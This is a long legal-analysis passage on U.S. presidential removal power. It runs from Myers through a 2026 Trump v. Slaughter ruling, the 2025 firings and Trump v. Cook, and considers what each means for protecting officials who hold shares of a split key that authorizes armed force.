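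Strictly, *Myers* decided only that the Senate could not share in removals. The case did not involve a law that let the president remove an officer on his own but limited his grounds, though Taft's language was broad enough to cast doubt on such laws too. Taft also accepted, following the 1886 naval case *United States v. Perkins*, that Congress could restrict a department head's power to dismiss the inferior officers whom that head appoints.

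### *Humphrey's Executor* and the premise about independence

Nine years later the Court considered whether Congress could limit the grounds for removal. President Hoover had reappointed William Humphrey to the Federal Trade Commission for a term ending in September 1938. The statute allowed the president to remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt accused Humphrey of none of these. He wrote to Humphrey that he wanted people of his own choosing, and later that he did not feel "your mind and my mind go along together". Humphrey would not resign, so Roosevelt removed him in October 1933. Humphrey died four months later, still insisting that he was a commissioner, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

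In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the executor without dissent. Justice George Sutherland's opinion first read the statute as allowing removal only on the listed grounds, then upheld that limit because of the kind of work the commission did. The commission investigated companies and reported to Congress, which the Court called quasi-legislative work. It also held hearings on unfair competition and could advise courts on antitrust decrees, which the Court called quasi-judicial. On this view, the commissioners exercised none of the president's power, so he had no constitutional claim to control them.

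Sutherland's reason for protecting such people was that someone who holds office only at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" against that person's will. This is a claim about human behaviour, so it applies to a keyholder as well as to a trade commissioner. A removable official may still refuse, as Duane refused Jackson, but a designer who counts that official's share as independent is relying on such a refusal.

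The same opinion left the president free to dismiss "purely executive" officers at will. Sutherland thought that they were the president's subordinates and that independence was not part of their job. He did not suggest that they would be braver than commissioners. An official whose only duty is to approve or refuse orders to armed units looks much more like a purely executive officer than a trade commissioner. The opinion would therefore probably not have protected a keyholder, although it contains the best judicial statement of why one needs protection.

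For decades the protections worked fairly well where they applied. Few presidents before Trump tried to remove a protected official, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Removal Power* (2026). The Court never defined the listed grounds for removal, however, and their meaning could matter as much as their validity. Some supporters of presidential power say that an official who disobeys a presidential directive has given cause for removal. *The Three Permissions* (Manners and Menand, 2021) argues instead that the grounds are narrow exceptions to a fixed term, and that none of them covers refusing to do what the president wants. In its reading, neglect and malfeasance cover failures to carry out the duties of the office faithfully, and inefficiency covers waste and ineptitude.

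Manners and Menand think that this also answers the constitutional objection. The president's duty is to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and the listed grounds let him remove anyone who is unfaithful or incompetent. This is a good answer if his duty is only to the statutes, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that officials also owe faithfulness to the policies voters elected him to carry out. A keyholder who refuses to sign would be protected under the first view but could be removed for refusing under the second. A statute could avoid the doubt by stating that declining to sign is not cause for removal.

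### *Wiener* and *Morrison*

*Wiener v. United States* (1958) extended *Humphrey's* to an official whom no statute expressly protected from removal. Myron Wiener sat on the War Claims Commission, which decided Americans' claims for losses inflicted by the enemy in the Second World War. President Eisenhower wanted his own people on the commission and dismissed him. The Court unanimously inferred that Congress had not meant to let the president remove commissioners at will, because their job was to judge claims on the evidence.

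Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that opinion. Long before either joined the Court, he and Taft had both taken part in a removal under the words "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" (Bamzai 2018). Taft, then president, acted only after a hearing had found that the grounds existed. That procedure would at least have given a keyholder time before removal.

*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) was the high point for congressional power. After Watergate, Congress had provided for independent counsels to investigate senior officials. A special court appointed them, and the attorney general could dismiss them only for good cause. Independent counsel Alexia Morrison was investigating whether Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department official, had misled Congress. Olson argued that her office was unconstitutional. Prosecution is a core executive function, so he seemed to have a strong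 case under *Humphrey's*.

The Court upheld the law seven to one. It stopped treating the "purely executive" label as decisive and asked instead whether the limit on removal kept the president from doing his constitutional job. The majority thought it did not, because Morrison was an inferior officer with a narrow task and the attorney general could still remove her for misconduct. Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, argued that the Constitution gives the president all of the executive power.

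If *Morrison*'s test had lasted, a keyholder could have made a respectable argument under it, because a single key share gives no power to start anything and the president keeps every other means of command. But in a footnote to the same opinion, the Court weakened *Humphrey's* by remarking that the trade commission's powers, even those of 1935, would now count as executive "at least to some degree".

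### How the exceptions shrank to two

From 2010 on, the Court kept the old precedents but refused to extend them. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board that polices the auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission appointed the board's members and could dismiss them only for good cause. The Court assumed that the president could dismiss the commissioners only for cause as well. The president therefore could not fire a board member who did badly, or fire a commissioner merely for disagreeing with him about whether there was good cause. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the two layers of protection were together unconstitutional. It struck down the board members' protection and left the board in place. A keyholder therefore gains nothing from having a second protected official between him and the president,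 and may lose his own protection because of it.

*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) began with the bureau's investigation of a California law firm. The bureau had a single director, who served a five-year term and whom the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court, again five to four on this point, held that Congress could not give such protection to one person heading an agency with significant executive power. The director could set policy without having to persuade colleagues, as members of a commission must. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, cited the early national banks as evidence that Congress had long been free to put some distance between the president and financial regulators.

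*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) makes it harder to argue that the majority's worry about one person acting alone does not apply to keyholders, who can do nothing alone. Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies under federal control, challenged the agency that supervised the companies. Like the consumer bureau, the agency had a single director protected from removal, but its powers were narrower. The Court struck down the protection anyway, saying it was in no position to weigh how important different agencies' powers were. The shareholders still won less than they wanted, because the directors had taken office properly and the unlawful protection did not by itself make their past acts void.

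By then, as the Congressional Research Service describes, the Court recognized "only two" exceptions to removal at will:

- **Expert commissions.** Congress could protect the members of a multimember body of experts that did not wield substantial executive power. This was what remained of *Humphrey's*.
- **Minor inferior officers.** Congress could protect inferior officers who had limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. This came mainly from *Morrison*.

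The Court called these the "outermost constitutional limits" of what Congress could do. It also wrote that the 1935 conclusion about the trade commission "has not withstood the test of time", which left it unclear whether any existing agency still fit the exception for expert commissions. A bipartisan board holding command keys would have met that exception's requirement on structure but not its requirement on power, unless a court accepted that authorizing the use of armed force is not a substantial executive power.

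The pressure on these protections came from both parties. Soon after *Collins*, President Biden fired the head of the Social Security Administration, another single director with statutory protection. An article for the Federalist Society read his actions as a sign that the executive branch doubted Congress's power over removal under presidents of both parties. In 2024 the Court went further in *Trump v. United States*, a case about whether former presidents can face criminal charges. It described aspects of the removal power as "preclusive", meaning that Congress cannot regulate them. The remark was not necessary to the result, and *Humphrey's* still bound the lower courts when President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

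## Trump v. Slaughter and the end of Humphrey's Executor

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three, in a case about the same agency and the same statutory language. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. He told her only that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Under the 1935 decision she should have won easily, but Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, thought the case was clearly in Trump's favor.

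### The argument in four steps

The majority's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president.
2. He cannot carry out every law alone, so other officials do most of the work. The power they use is his, and they are his assistants.
3. An assistant he could not dismiss could use that power against his wishes, and he would then be sharing it.
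4. He must therefore be able to dismiss at will everyone within his "general administrative control", a phrase from *Myers*.

The dissenters accept that there is only one president but deny that he shares his power with every official he can dismiss only for cause.

Roberts relied mostly on history to show that the president has this removal power. After independence, nearly every state had a governor who could act only with the consent of a council. The delegates of 1787 had experience with this arrangement and chose a president without such a council. Charles Pinckney told them, "Give him an able Council and it will thwart him", and said a weak one would only shield him from blame.

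A governor who needs his council's consent is in nearly the same position as a president who needs other keyholders' signatures. The resemblance is closest in a passage Roberts quoted from *Federalist* No. 70, where Alexander Hamilton warned that the unity of the executive is destroyed if power belongs "ostensibly" to one man but is subject "to the control and co-operation of others". Hamilton's phrase fairly describes a threshold scheme. In a 5-of-7 scheme where the president holds one share, he needs the cooperation of at least four other people before any order is valid.

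How much the decision weakens the case for command keys depends on whether the power to fire keyholders is enough to make a signature requirement acceptable. The statute before the Court limited dismissal and did not require the president to get anyone's signature. Roberts's remedy was to let the president dismiss his deputies at will, which would make them truly his subordinates. On that reading, Congress could still require several signatures as long as the president could replace anyone who refused to sign. On a stricter reading, Hamilton condemned the need for other people's signatures itself, and the power to fire the keyholders does not cure it. The first reading fits the opinion better, but it permits only keyholders whom the president can replace.

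In reply, the dissent makes the good point that Hamilton still believed removals needed the Senate's consent when he argued for a single president, so he apparently did not think that having one president implied removal at will. Roberts answered that "displace", Hamilton's word for what needed the Senate's consent, may have meant "replace".

### Who takes the blame

The majority's practical argument is that voters can hold a president responsible only for officials he can dismiss. Roberts cited Hamilton's warning that when several people are in charge, they accuse each other and the public cannot tell who is responsible for a bad measure. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Rogers (2026) applied the same argument to the labor board in *The executive branch needs an executive*.

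A well-designed key system would answer part of this objection. Hamilton complained that a council hides who did what, but a key system can record who signed each order and who refused. The record has to be separate from the signature, because Shamir's scheme recovers the same key whichever keyholders take part. If the government published that record after a disaster, voters would know whom to blame, though they still could not get a protected keyholder dismissed.

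Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that accountability matters. But she argued that stability and impartial administration matter too, and that weighing these values is a job for Congress and the president. She quoted Justice Joseph Story, who feared in 1833 that an unchecked removal power would turn officials into "mere tools and creatures" of the president. She also pointed out that a president can still influence a protected commission. He often names its chair, and he can put pressure on its budget and dismiss members for misconduct.

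That reply is more convincing for trade commissioners than for keyholders. A keyholder has essentially one decision to make, and a president cannot get the keyholder's signature by naming a chair or cutting a budget. A protected keyholder would therefore be more independent of the president than Slaughter was. That independence is the purpose of a split key, but it also strengthens the majority's objection.

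### Why the trade commission's work counts as executive

In Humphrey's Executor (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld removal protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, reasoning that they exercised no executive power. In Trump v. Slaughter, the Court examined three of the commission's functions and found all of them executive.

The commission writes binding rules. Congress told it to deal with "unfair or deceptive" practices and let it decide which practices those are. *Humphrey's* had called this work quasi-legislative, but the majority regards filling in a statute's details as part of carrying it out. The commission also decides cases itself, and it can order a company to comply, under threat of monetary penalties, before the case reaches a court. It also files lawsuits, and in September 2025 a court entered a $2.5 billion judgment in its case against Amazon. In the majority's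 view, deciding whether to sue and what to ask for is at the core of executive power.

Roberts turned this into a general rule that an agency executing a congressional mandate against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". Sotomayor objected that the commission of 1935 could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions, so its character had not changed much. She was probably right, but the majority's ruling did not depend on a change, because it held that the 1935 Court had mislabelled the commission's work from the start. The Court had partly admitted this in a *Morrison* footnote in 1988.

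Congress can still protect officials who exercise no executive power. Roberts mentioned work that is purely "investigative and informative" and helps Congress to legislate. He also noted that some bodies with congressional charters, such as the Boy Scouts, Georgetown University and the Society of American Florists, have no government power. A board whose consent sends armed units into a city is very different from these bodies. An official who only received a copy of every order and reported on it to Congress would have a much better claim to protection, but could not block an order.

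### Text, practice and precedent

The dissent begins by noting that the Constitution mentions no way to remove officials except impeachment, which is a power of Congress. The clause about faithful execution imposes a duty on the president and does not mention dismissals. The president cannot even appoint senior officers alone, since Congress must first create the office and the Senate must consent. Sotomayor added that Parliament had often limited the English Crown's power to dismiss officials, and that it would be odd if the founders had given a president more power than the king had without saying so.

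The majority reasoned that the power to remove officers is part of "the executive Power" and follows from having a single president, as the First Congress recognized in 1789. On this view, the Constitution gives the president that power, so Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit his power to pardon. Sotomayor replied that the Constitution mentions pardons but not a presidential removal power. She also thought that the House in 1789 had decided only that the Senate had no part in removals, not that Congress could not restrict them. Roberts called the two questions "one and the same", which is hard to reconcile with how many scholars, including some on his side, read the debate.

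The dissenters' strongest support comes from historical practice. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads, and it allowed the president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Over the next 140 years Congress gave similar protection to the members of dozens of other bodies, and presidents of both parties signed the laws. The government's lawyers could cite only one signing statement in which a president questioned such a protection. Sotomayor argued that if the Constitution is silent on the question, such a long agreement between the two elected branches should count heavily.

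Roberts replied that a practice can be common and still unconstitutional, citing *INS v. Chadha* (1983). That decision struck down the legislative veto, which let a single house of Congress cancel an executive decision, even though Congress had written nearly 300 such vetoes into law over 50 years. Sotomayor pointed out that *Chadha* enforced explicit text about how Congress must pass laws, and that no comparable text exists on removal. Her distinction seems sound, and it leaves the majority relying on the events of 1789 and on its inference from the Constitution's creation of a single president.

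Roberts justified overruling *Humphrey's* on the grounds that it was badly reasoned, inconsistent with later cases and unworkable. He listed five readings of the precedent from recent opinions and briefs, ranging from removal protection for every multimember agency to protection only for agencies just like the Federal Trade Commission of 1935. Sotomayor blamed much of the recent confusion on the Court's emergency orders, in which it had abandoned *Humphrey's* in practice before overruling it.

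They also disagreed about reliance. Congress had built agencies on the assumption that *Humphrey's* was good law. Within weeks of the decision in 1935, the House added removal protections to the labor board's bill and cited the case as the reason. Roberts answered that no branch may claim another's power by "adverse possession", the rule that lets a squatter eventually own land. He also doubted that the agencies had ever been independent of politics, because in his view an agency free of the president often becomes more obedient to Congress.

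In discussing reliance, Sotomayor argues that an agency's other safeguards depend on removal protections, a point that applies directly to command keys. By law, no more than three of the five trade commissioners may belong to the same party, but a president can avoid this limit by firing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty. When the Court ruled, the commission had two members left. Enough firings could leave a board with only its chair. A statute that required keyholders from both parties would have the same weakness.

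Roberts noted in a footnote that when the Court finds a removal protection invalid, it has usually struck down only the protection and left the rest of the statute in force. A board of keyholders that lost its protection in court would therefore probably keep its key shares.

### What the Court left undecided

The majority declined to define the outer limits of executive power. It set aside the Federal Reserve, whose history it considered distinctive, and the judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court, who lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the opinion except this part and did not write separately to explain why.

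Sotomayor thought that these gaps would produce "chaos". The Court has long held that executive bodies use executive power when they decide cases, so it is unclear why Tax Court judges might keep their protection. It is also unclear what would happen to boards that mostly decide cases but also do other things. The majority approvingly quoted James Madison's "chain of dependence", which runs from the president down to the "lowest officers". Read literally, that phrase would include inferior officers and perhaps ordinary civil servants. At oral argument, the government did not deny that its reasoning applied to inferior officers.

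The majority answered that it was deciding only the case before it, and that the other side's position was harder to limit than its own. Slaughter's lawyers had proposed that courts accept any reasonable restriction on removal. Roberts replied that Congress could then take over the Environmental Protection Agency, the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor observed that *Humphrey's* had been law for 90 years without Congress doing so.

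The two sides are closer on armed force than the vote suggests. Slaughter conceded that a president must be able to remove "purely executive" officers at will. Sotomayor wrote in a footnote that *Humphrey's* would still let the Court intervene if Congress kept a president from doing his constitutional job "in areas like war or foreign affairs".

### Gorsuch's ratchet

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about what happens to the agencies' powers. Congress gave independent agencies authority to write rules, judge disputes and in effect create crimes, and it may well have done so because *Humphrey's* seemed to guarantee that presidents would not control them. With that independence gone, those powers in practice belong to the president.

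Gorsuch worried most about the combined effect of these agencies' powers. A company that the White House dislikes might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but it might not survive if the trade commission also made a rule against its usual way of doing business and it was prosecuted for a new crime that the securities regulator had just announced. Dodds (2026), in *Supreme Court ruling in Trump v. Slaughter turbocharges presidential power*, also concluded that the decision had greatly strengthened the executive branch.

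Congress cannot easily take these powers back, a difficulty Gorsuch called a "ratchet effect". It handed them over by simple majority, but a president who wants to keep them will veto a repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

The same thing could happen with command keys. Suppose Congress authorizes a large automated force on the understanding that protected officials will hold most of the key shares, and a court later strikes down the protection but leaves the rest of the law in place. The president would then have the force and could replace the keyholders. Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto and undo an arrangement it would never have approved.

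Gorsuch's main remedy is for courts to enforce limits on how much lawmaking and judging Congress can hand to agencies. This would not help much here, because those limits mostly concern rules for private conduct. He also mentions Congress's control of spending, which is more promising because Congress can refuse to fund a force without passing a law that the president could veto. Congress could also provide in the original statute that the authority to use the force lapses if a court strikes down the keyholders' protection from removal.

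Congress has other options for bodies it creates or redesigns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It could require a quorum, so that an agency cannot act with too few members, or a supermajority vote, so that the president's party needs at least one vote from the other party. The Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedural rules for agencies. Such rules can slow an agency down or stop it from acting, as the report acknowledges.

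These rules resemble a threshold, and Congress's wording matters once the president can fire members. Suppose a board has five keyholders, three from the president's party and two from the other, and four must approve an order. If the president fires the two who oppose him, the remaining three cannot approve the order until he fills a seat. If the rule instead requires four-fifths of the members in office, those three can approve it immediately. A cryptographic threshold works like the fixed number, so the president would still have to get a working share to a compliant replacement.

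### How far the decision reaches

Little dispute remains over the president's power to remove members of multimember regulatory boards. Even before *Slaughter*, the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld Trump's firings at the labor board and at the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit*, 2025). The Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now remove members of dozens of such boards at will.

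Kettl (2026), in *Slaughter and the expansion of presidential power*, suggested that the decision might be just the start of a much broader reshaping of the executive branch. Whether he is right depends largely on how the ruling affects lower-ranking officials. The Supreme Court had twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of certain inferior officers appointed by department heads, and *Slaughter* neither overruled nor endorsed those cases. It is also unclear whether a president can personally dismiss an officer appointed by a department head.

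A federal trial judge in New York took up part of this in October, in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026). The case concerns the firing of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor for nearly ten years whose father, James Comey, is a former FBI director and an opponent of Trump. The Justice Department dismissed her in July 2025 with an email that cited Article II. The attorney general appoints prosecutors of her rank, and civil service law allows their removal only for a cause that promotes "the efficiency of the service", after notice and a chance to respond. The government argued that if the statutes did not permit the firing, their limits were unconstitutional.

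Judge Jesse Furman rejected that argument, writing that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). Prosecuting crimes is at least as executive as anything the Federal Trade Commission does, so if the ruling stands, some people who exercise executive power can still have legal protection from dismissal, provided they are far enough down the hierarchy. But this is one trial judge's decision, and higher courts may disagree.

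In autumn 2026, an appeals court was due to consider a related case about the firing of two immigration judges, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power*. Immigration judges decide cases but work for the Justice Department, so the case could test both the possible exception for adjudicators and the protection of lower officials.

The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let Shira Perlmutter, the register of copyrights, stay in office, as Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) reported. Her case has produced less law than its headlines suggest, because the order lasts only while her lawsuit continues and the dispute is partly about who has the statutory power to dismiss her. The administration has since asked the appeals court again to let it remove her in the meantime, according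 to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

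## The firings of 2025 and how far courts undid them

President Trump began firing legally protected officials in January 2025, seventeen months before the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Because that precedent still stood, many of these officials had about as much legal protection as a keyholder could hope for. What happened to them is the best available evidence of how well that protection works once a president decides to ignore it.

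Trump dismissed dozens of members of independent commissions, and members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service. His administration seldom tried to show misconduct and instead argued that the statutes limiting his grounds for removal were unconstitutional.

The National Labor Relations Board decides disputes between employers and workers. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees. The special counsel protects government whistleblowers and is unrelated to the special prosecutors who share the title. Inspectors general look for waste and abuse inside their own agencies.

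| Official | Dismissed | Reason given | Legal protection | Time out of office | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 17 inspectors general | 24 January 2025 | "Changing priorities" | 30 days' notice to Congress, with detailed reasons | Out since | A judge found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who sued |
| Gwynne Wilcox, labor board | 27 January 2025 | Did not share the administration's objectives | Removal only for neglect or malfeasance | Out since, except for about three weeks | Appeals court upheld the firing |
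| Hampton Dellinger, special counsel | 7 February 2025 | None | Removal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance | Three days, then out again from 5 March | Dropped his lawsuit |
| Cathy Harris, merit board | 10 February 2025 | None | Same as Dellinger | Out since, except for about six weeks | Appeals court upheld the firing |
| Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, trade commission | 18 March 2025 | Continued service inconsistent with the administration's priorities | Same as Dellinger | Slaughter out since, except for about ten days; Bedoya never returned | Bedoya resigned in June 2025; Slaughter lost in June 2026 |
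| Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka Jr., consumer safety commission | May 2025 | Presidential authority to restructure the agency | Removal only for neglect or malfeasance | Out since, except for 13 June to 23 July 2025 | Supreme Court let the firings take effect |
| Shira Perlmutter, register of copyrights | 10 May 2025 | None | Disputed; perhaps only the Librarian of Congress can remove her | Four months | In office while her lawsuit continues |
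| Lisa Cook, Federal Reserve | 25 August 2025 | Alleged mortgage fraud | Removal only "for cause" | None | In office; the White House is trying again |

### Out by email, back by court order

Most of these officials were fired by a single email, and they had to sue to get their jobs back. A judge restored Dellinger within three days and Harris within eight. Wilcox and the consumer safety commissioners waited about five weeks, and Slaughter and Perlmutter about four months. A president who fired a keyholder to get a command signed might need less time than the judge took to restore Dellinger.

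While back in office, Dellinger asked the merit board to pause some of the administration's firings of thousands of recently hired civil servants. On 5 March 2025 Harris, whom a judge had also restored, ordered the Agriculture Department to take back more than 5,000 workers for 45 days. Two officials whom the president had already fired thus obstructed him for a few weeks, which is some evidence that legal protection can work. Also on 5 March, an appeals court let Trump remove Dellinger again. Dellinger gave up his legal fight the next day, saying that his odds at the Supreme Court were long.

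The inspectors general had weaker protection. The president may remove them for any reason, but he must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation. Trump did neither. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025, eight months after the firings, that he had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors who had sued, because he could give the notice and dismiss them a month later. Many crises could end within 30 days, so a notice rule might be useful to a keyholder if a court enforced it at once rather than months later.

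Repeated reversals like those in Wilcox's case would create a different practical problem. She was fired on 27 January, and court orders then put her back in office on 6 March, out on 28 March, back on 7 April and out again on 9 April. If she had held a key share, the people running the system would have had to cut it off or restore it five times in less than eleven weeks. They would also have needed a rule for handling opposite instructions from a court and the White House.

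### Why the Supreme Court preferred to keep them out

A lawsuit over a firing can last more than a year, so it matters who holds the office in the meantime. On 22 May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Supreme Court granted the government a stay suspending the rulings that had put Wilcox and Harris back to work.

In a two-page unsigned order, the majority thought the government was likely to show that both boards exercise "considerable executive power", though it declined to decide whether they fell within an exception. It judged that wrongly letting a dismissed officer go on using executive power against the president's wishes would do more harm than wrongly keeping her from performing her duties. It added that a stay would avoid the disruption of repeatedly removing and reinstating officers while the case went on.

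Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the majority had misdescribed both sides of this comparison. In her view, the harm on one side was that the public was losing board members whom the president did not fully control, as Congress had intended, rather than that Wilcox and Harris would "love to keep serving in their nifty jobs". The interest on the other side belonged to the president rather than to the government as a whole, since Congress is part of the government too. Fourteen presidents had lived with such limits since 1935, so she doubted that this one urgently needed relief from them before the Court had heard the case. She also pointed out that both women were back at work when the case arrived, so the stay itself caused a disruption.

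Kagan's criticism of the comparison is convincing, but courts would apply the majority's approach to a dismissed keyholder. The government would argue that wrongly keeping an official who can block the use of armed force does more damage than wrongly keeping a labor board member. The keyholder's lawyers could argue, as Wilcox could not, that nobody can recall an attack that a replacement has helped to authorize, whereas a labor board can later reconsider a bad decision. It is hard to guess which argument would win.

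Two months later the Court came close to making the *Wilcox* comparison a general rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Lets CPSC Firings Stand*, Trump had fired the three Democratic members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission in May, asserting authority to restructure the agency. District Judge Matthew Maddox reinstated them on 13 June. On 23 July the Supreme Court stayed his ruling in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), holding in a few sentences that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the case. It told lower courts that its interim orders do not settle the law but should guide them in similar disputes.

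Kagan objected that the majority had now supported one barely explained order with another. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the stay but would also have taken up the underlying question immediately. He reasoned that lower courts cannot overrule a Supreme Court precedent, so waiting for their views would mostly prolong the uncertainty. The Court did not take up the question until September, and it then took nine more months to decide. Throughout that time *Humphrey's Executor* was formally good law, but it did not keep a labor board member, a consumer safety commissioner or a trade commissioner in office.

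### Boards that could not act

By firing members, Trump left several boards without the quorum they need to make decisions.

- **National Labor Relations Board.** The board needs three members, and Wilcox's dismissal left two. Proskauer's *NLRB Stalemate Continues* notes that her reinstatement restored the quorum until the Supreme Court blocked her return on 9 April. The board then could not decide cases until the Senate confirmed new members in December 2025.
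- **Merit Systems Protection Board.** After a colleague retired, Harris's final removal left one member, and the board had no quorum until October 2025. Federal workers whom the administration dismissed in that period could file appeals, but the board could not rule on them.
- **Consumer Product Safety Commission.** The commission lost its quorum in 2025 and regained it only on 7 August 2026, when the Senate confirmed two new members by 51 votes to 47, according to Product Law Perspective.
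- **Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.** Trump dismissed two of its Democratic members in January 2025, and it lacked a quorum until that October.
- **Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.** Trump dismissed three members of this body, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, and left it with one.

The Federal Trade Commission kept working because its rules set the quorum at a majority of the members in office, so firing two commissioners lowered the number needed to act.

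A lost quorum restrains a president only when he needs the board to act. A president who wants fewer rulings for dismissed workers benefits when the merit board lacks a quorum. But if he needs a board's approval, firing its members delays him until he can fill the seats, which took between about eight months and more than a year in these cases. Firing holders of command keys would cause the same problem where a fixed number of keyholders must act, though a president who could name acting keyholders would avoid most of the delay.

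### Slaughter left and Cook stayed

Slaughter and Cook both had statutory protection, sued within days or weeks, and won in the trial court. But Slaughter has been out of office for nearly all of the time since her dismissal, while Cook has stayed in office throughout.

| | Slaughter | Cook |
|---|---|---|
| President announces the firing | 18 March 2025 | 25 August 2025 |
| Trial court rules for the official | 17 July 2025 | 9 September 2025 |
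| Appeals court refuses a stay | 2 September 2025 | 15 September 2025 |
| Supreme Court's interim action | Chief Justice suspends her return on 8 September; full Court grants a stay on 22 September | Postpones a decision and leaves her in office |
| Supreme Court's ruling | 29 June 2026, against her | 29 June 2026, for her |

The appeals court had let Slaughter return in September because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned her own agency, the trade commission. Judges could hardly distinguish the 1935 precedent from her case, though they perhaps could in a case about a labor board. The Supreme Court granted the stay anyway and agreed to reconsider the precedent. That order came while Cook's case was pending, and The New York Sun's *In Possible Warning Sign for Lisa Cook* described it as a bad sign for her.

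The government fought the Slaughter and Cook cases on different grounds. It argued that Slaughter's protection from removal was unconstitutional, but it accepted that Cook's was valid and argued that Trump had met its requirements. The Court had also signalled in *Wilcox* that it regarded the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as a special case.

The people who would have had to carry out each firing also behaved differently. The trade commission's chairman, whom Trump had picked on his first day in office, said the president had the authority to dismiss Slaughter, and she lost her post at once. The Federal Reserve said it would abide by the courts' decision, and it let Cook keep working. The trial judge in her case ordered the central bank's chairman and board not to put the president's letter into effect. In a command key system, the equivalent would be an order to whoever can cut off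 a key share or issue a new one. That person would have to receive the order before acting, or be willing to wait for it.

### What *Trump v. Cook* decided

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter online accusing Cook of naming two homes as her principal residence in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve, to get better loan terms. She denies fraud. Less than half an hour after Pulte's post, Trump wrote that she "must resign, now!!!". Five days later he sent a letter purporting to fire her for cause. No president had tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111 years.

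In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court refused to suspend the order protecting Cook. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion, joined by Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson. The majority rejected three arguments, and Roberts wrote that accepting any one of them would have turned for-cause protection into something close to removal at will.

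The government first argued that courts could not review the president's judgment that he had cause, though it conceded that a court could step in if he named no cause at all. Roberts replied that a court cannot tell whether a president has named a cause without deciding what counts as one. Apart from impeachment, only the president can remove a governor, but that does not let him do it for any reason he likes. Congress could have barred judicial review but had not.

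The two sides also disagreed about what "cause" means. The government thought it included any concern about a person's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, but not a policy disagreement alone. Cook argued that it covered only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post, so private conduct before her appointment could never count. The Court rejected both definitions and set what it called a "substantial threshold". Judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, whether it has any connection with the governor's duties, and whether it shows unfitness or the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement.

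Roberts worried that under a looser test, any past mistake could become a pretext for removal. Knowing this, a governor might vote differently. A keyholder would face the same pressure, and probably more of it, because a president who badly needs one signature has a strong reason to search that person's old mortgage papers. But the Court tied its threshold to the Federal Reserve's unusual history and role, so a keyholder whose statute said only "for cause" could not count on it.

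Cook won on procedure. Under two decisions from 1901 and 1903, an officer who has a fixed term and is removable only for cause must get notice and a hearing before being removed. Congress used that form of tenure when it created the Federal Reserve in 1913, and the Court presumed that Congress knew it carried these requirements. The president does not have to meet the governor or hold a trial, and an exchange of documents is enough. But the governor must receive some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A social media post demanding Cook's resignation offered none of these, so the Court considered her removal void from the start.

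Finally, the government argued that even a governor whom the president had fired illegally must stay out of office until the lawsuit ended, and could then perhaps collect back pay. This point matters most for officials who hold a key, because back pay does not protect the public if a replacement has already signed. Roberts relied on an old division between courts of law, which decided who was entitled to an office, and courts of equity, which could issue injunctions to protect the person already in the office until a court of law ruled. A modern federal court has both powers, so it may order that a governor remain in office during the lawsuit if she is likely to win.

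The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) interprets this part as clarifying what courts can do for removed officers generally. That seems right, but the requirement that an officer be likely to win excludes most of the people in the first table. The majority stopped once it found the government's legal arguments weak, so it never weighed the harms on each side or revisited the *Wilcox* comparison. Only Jackson did, arguing in a separate opinion that a president who has no right to fire someone suffers no injury from having to keep her.

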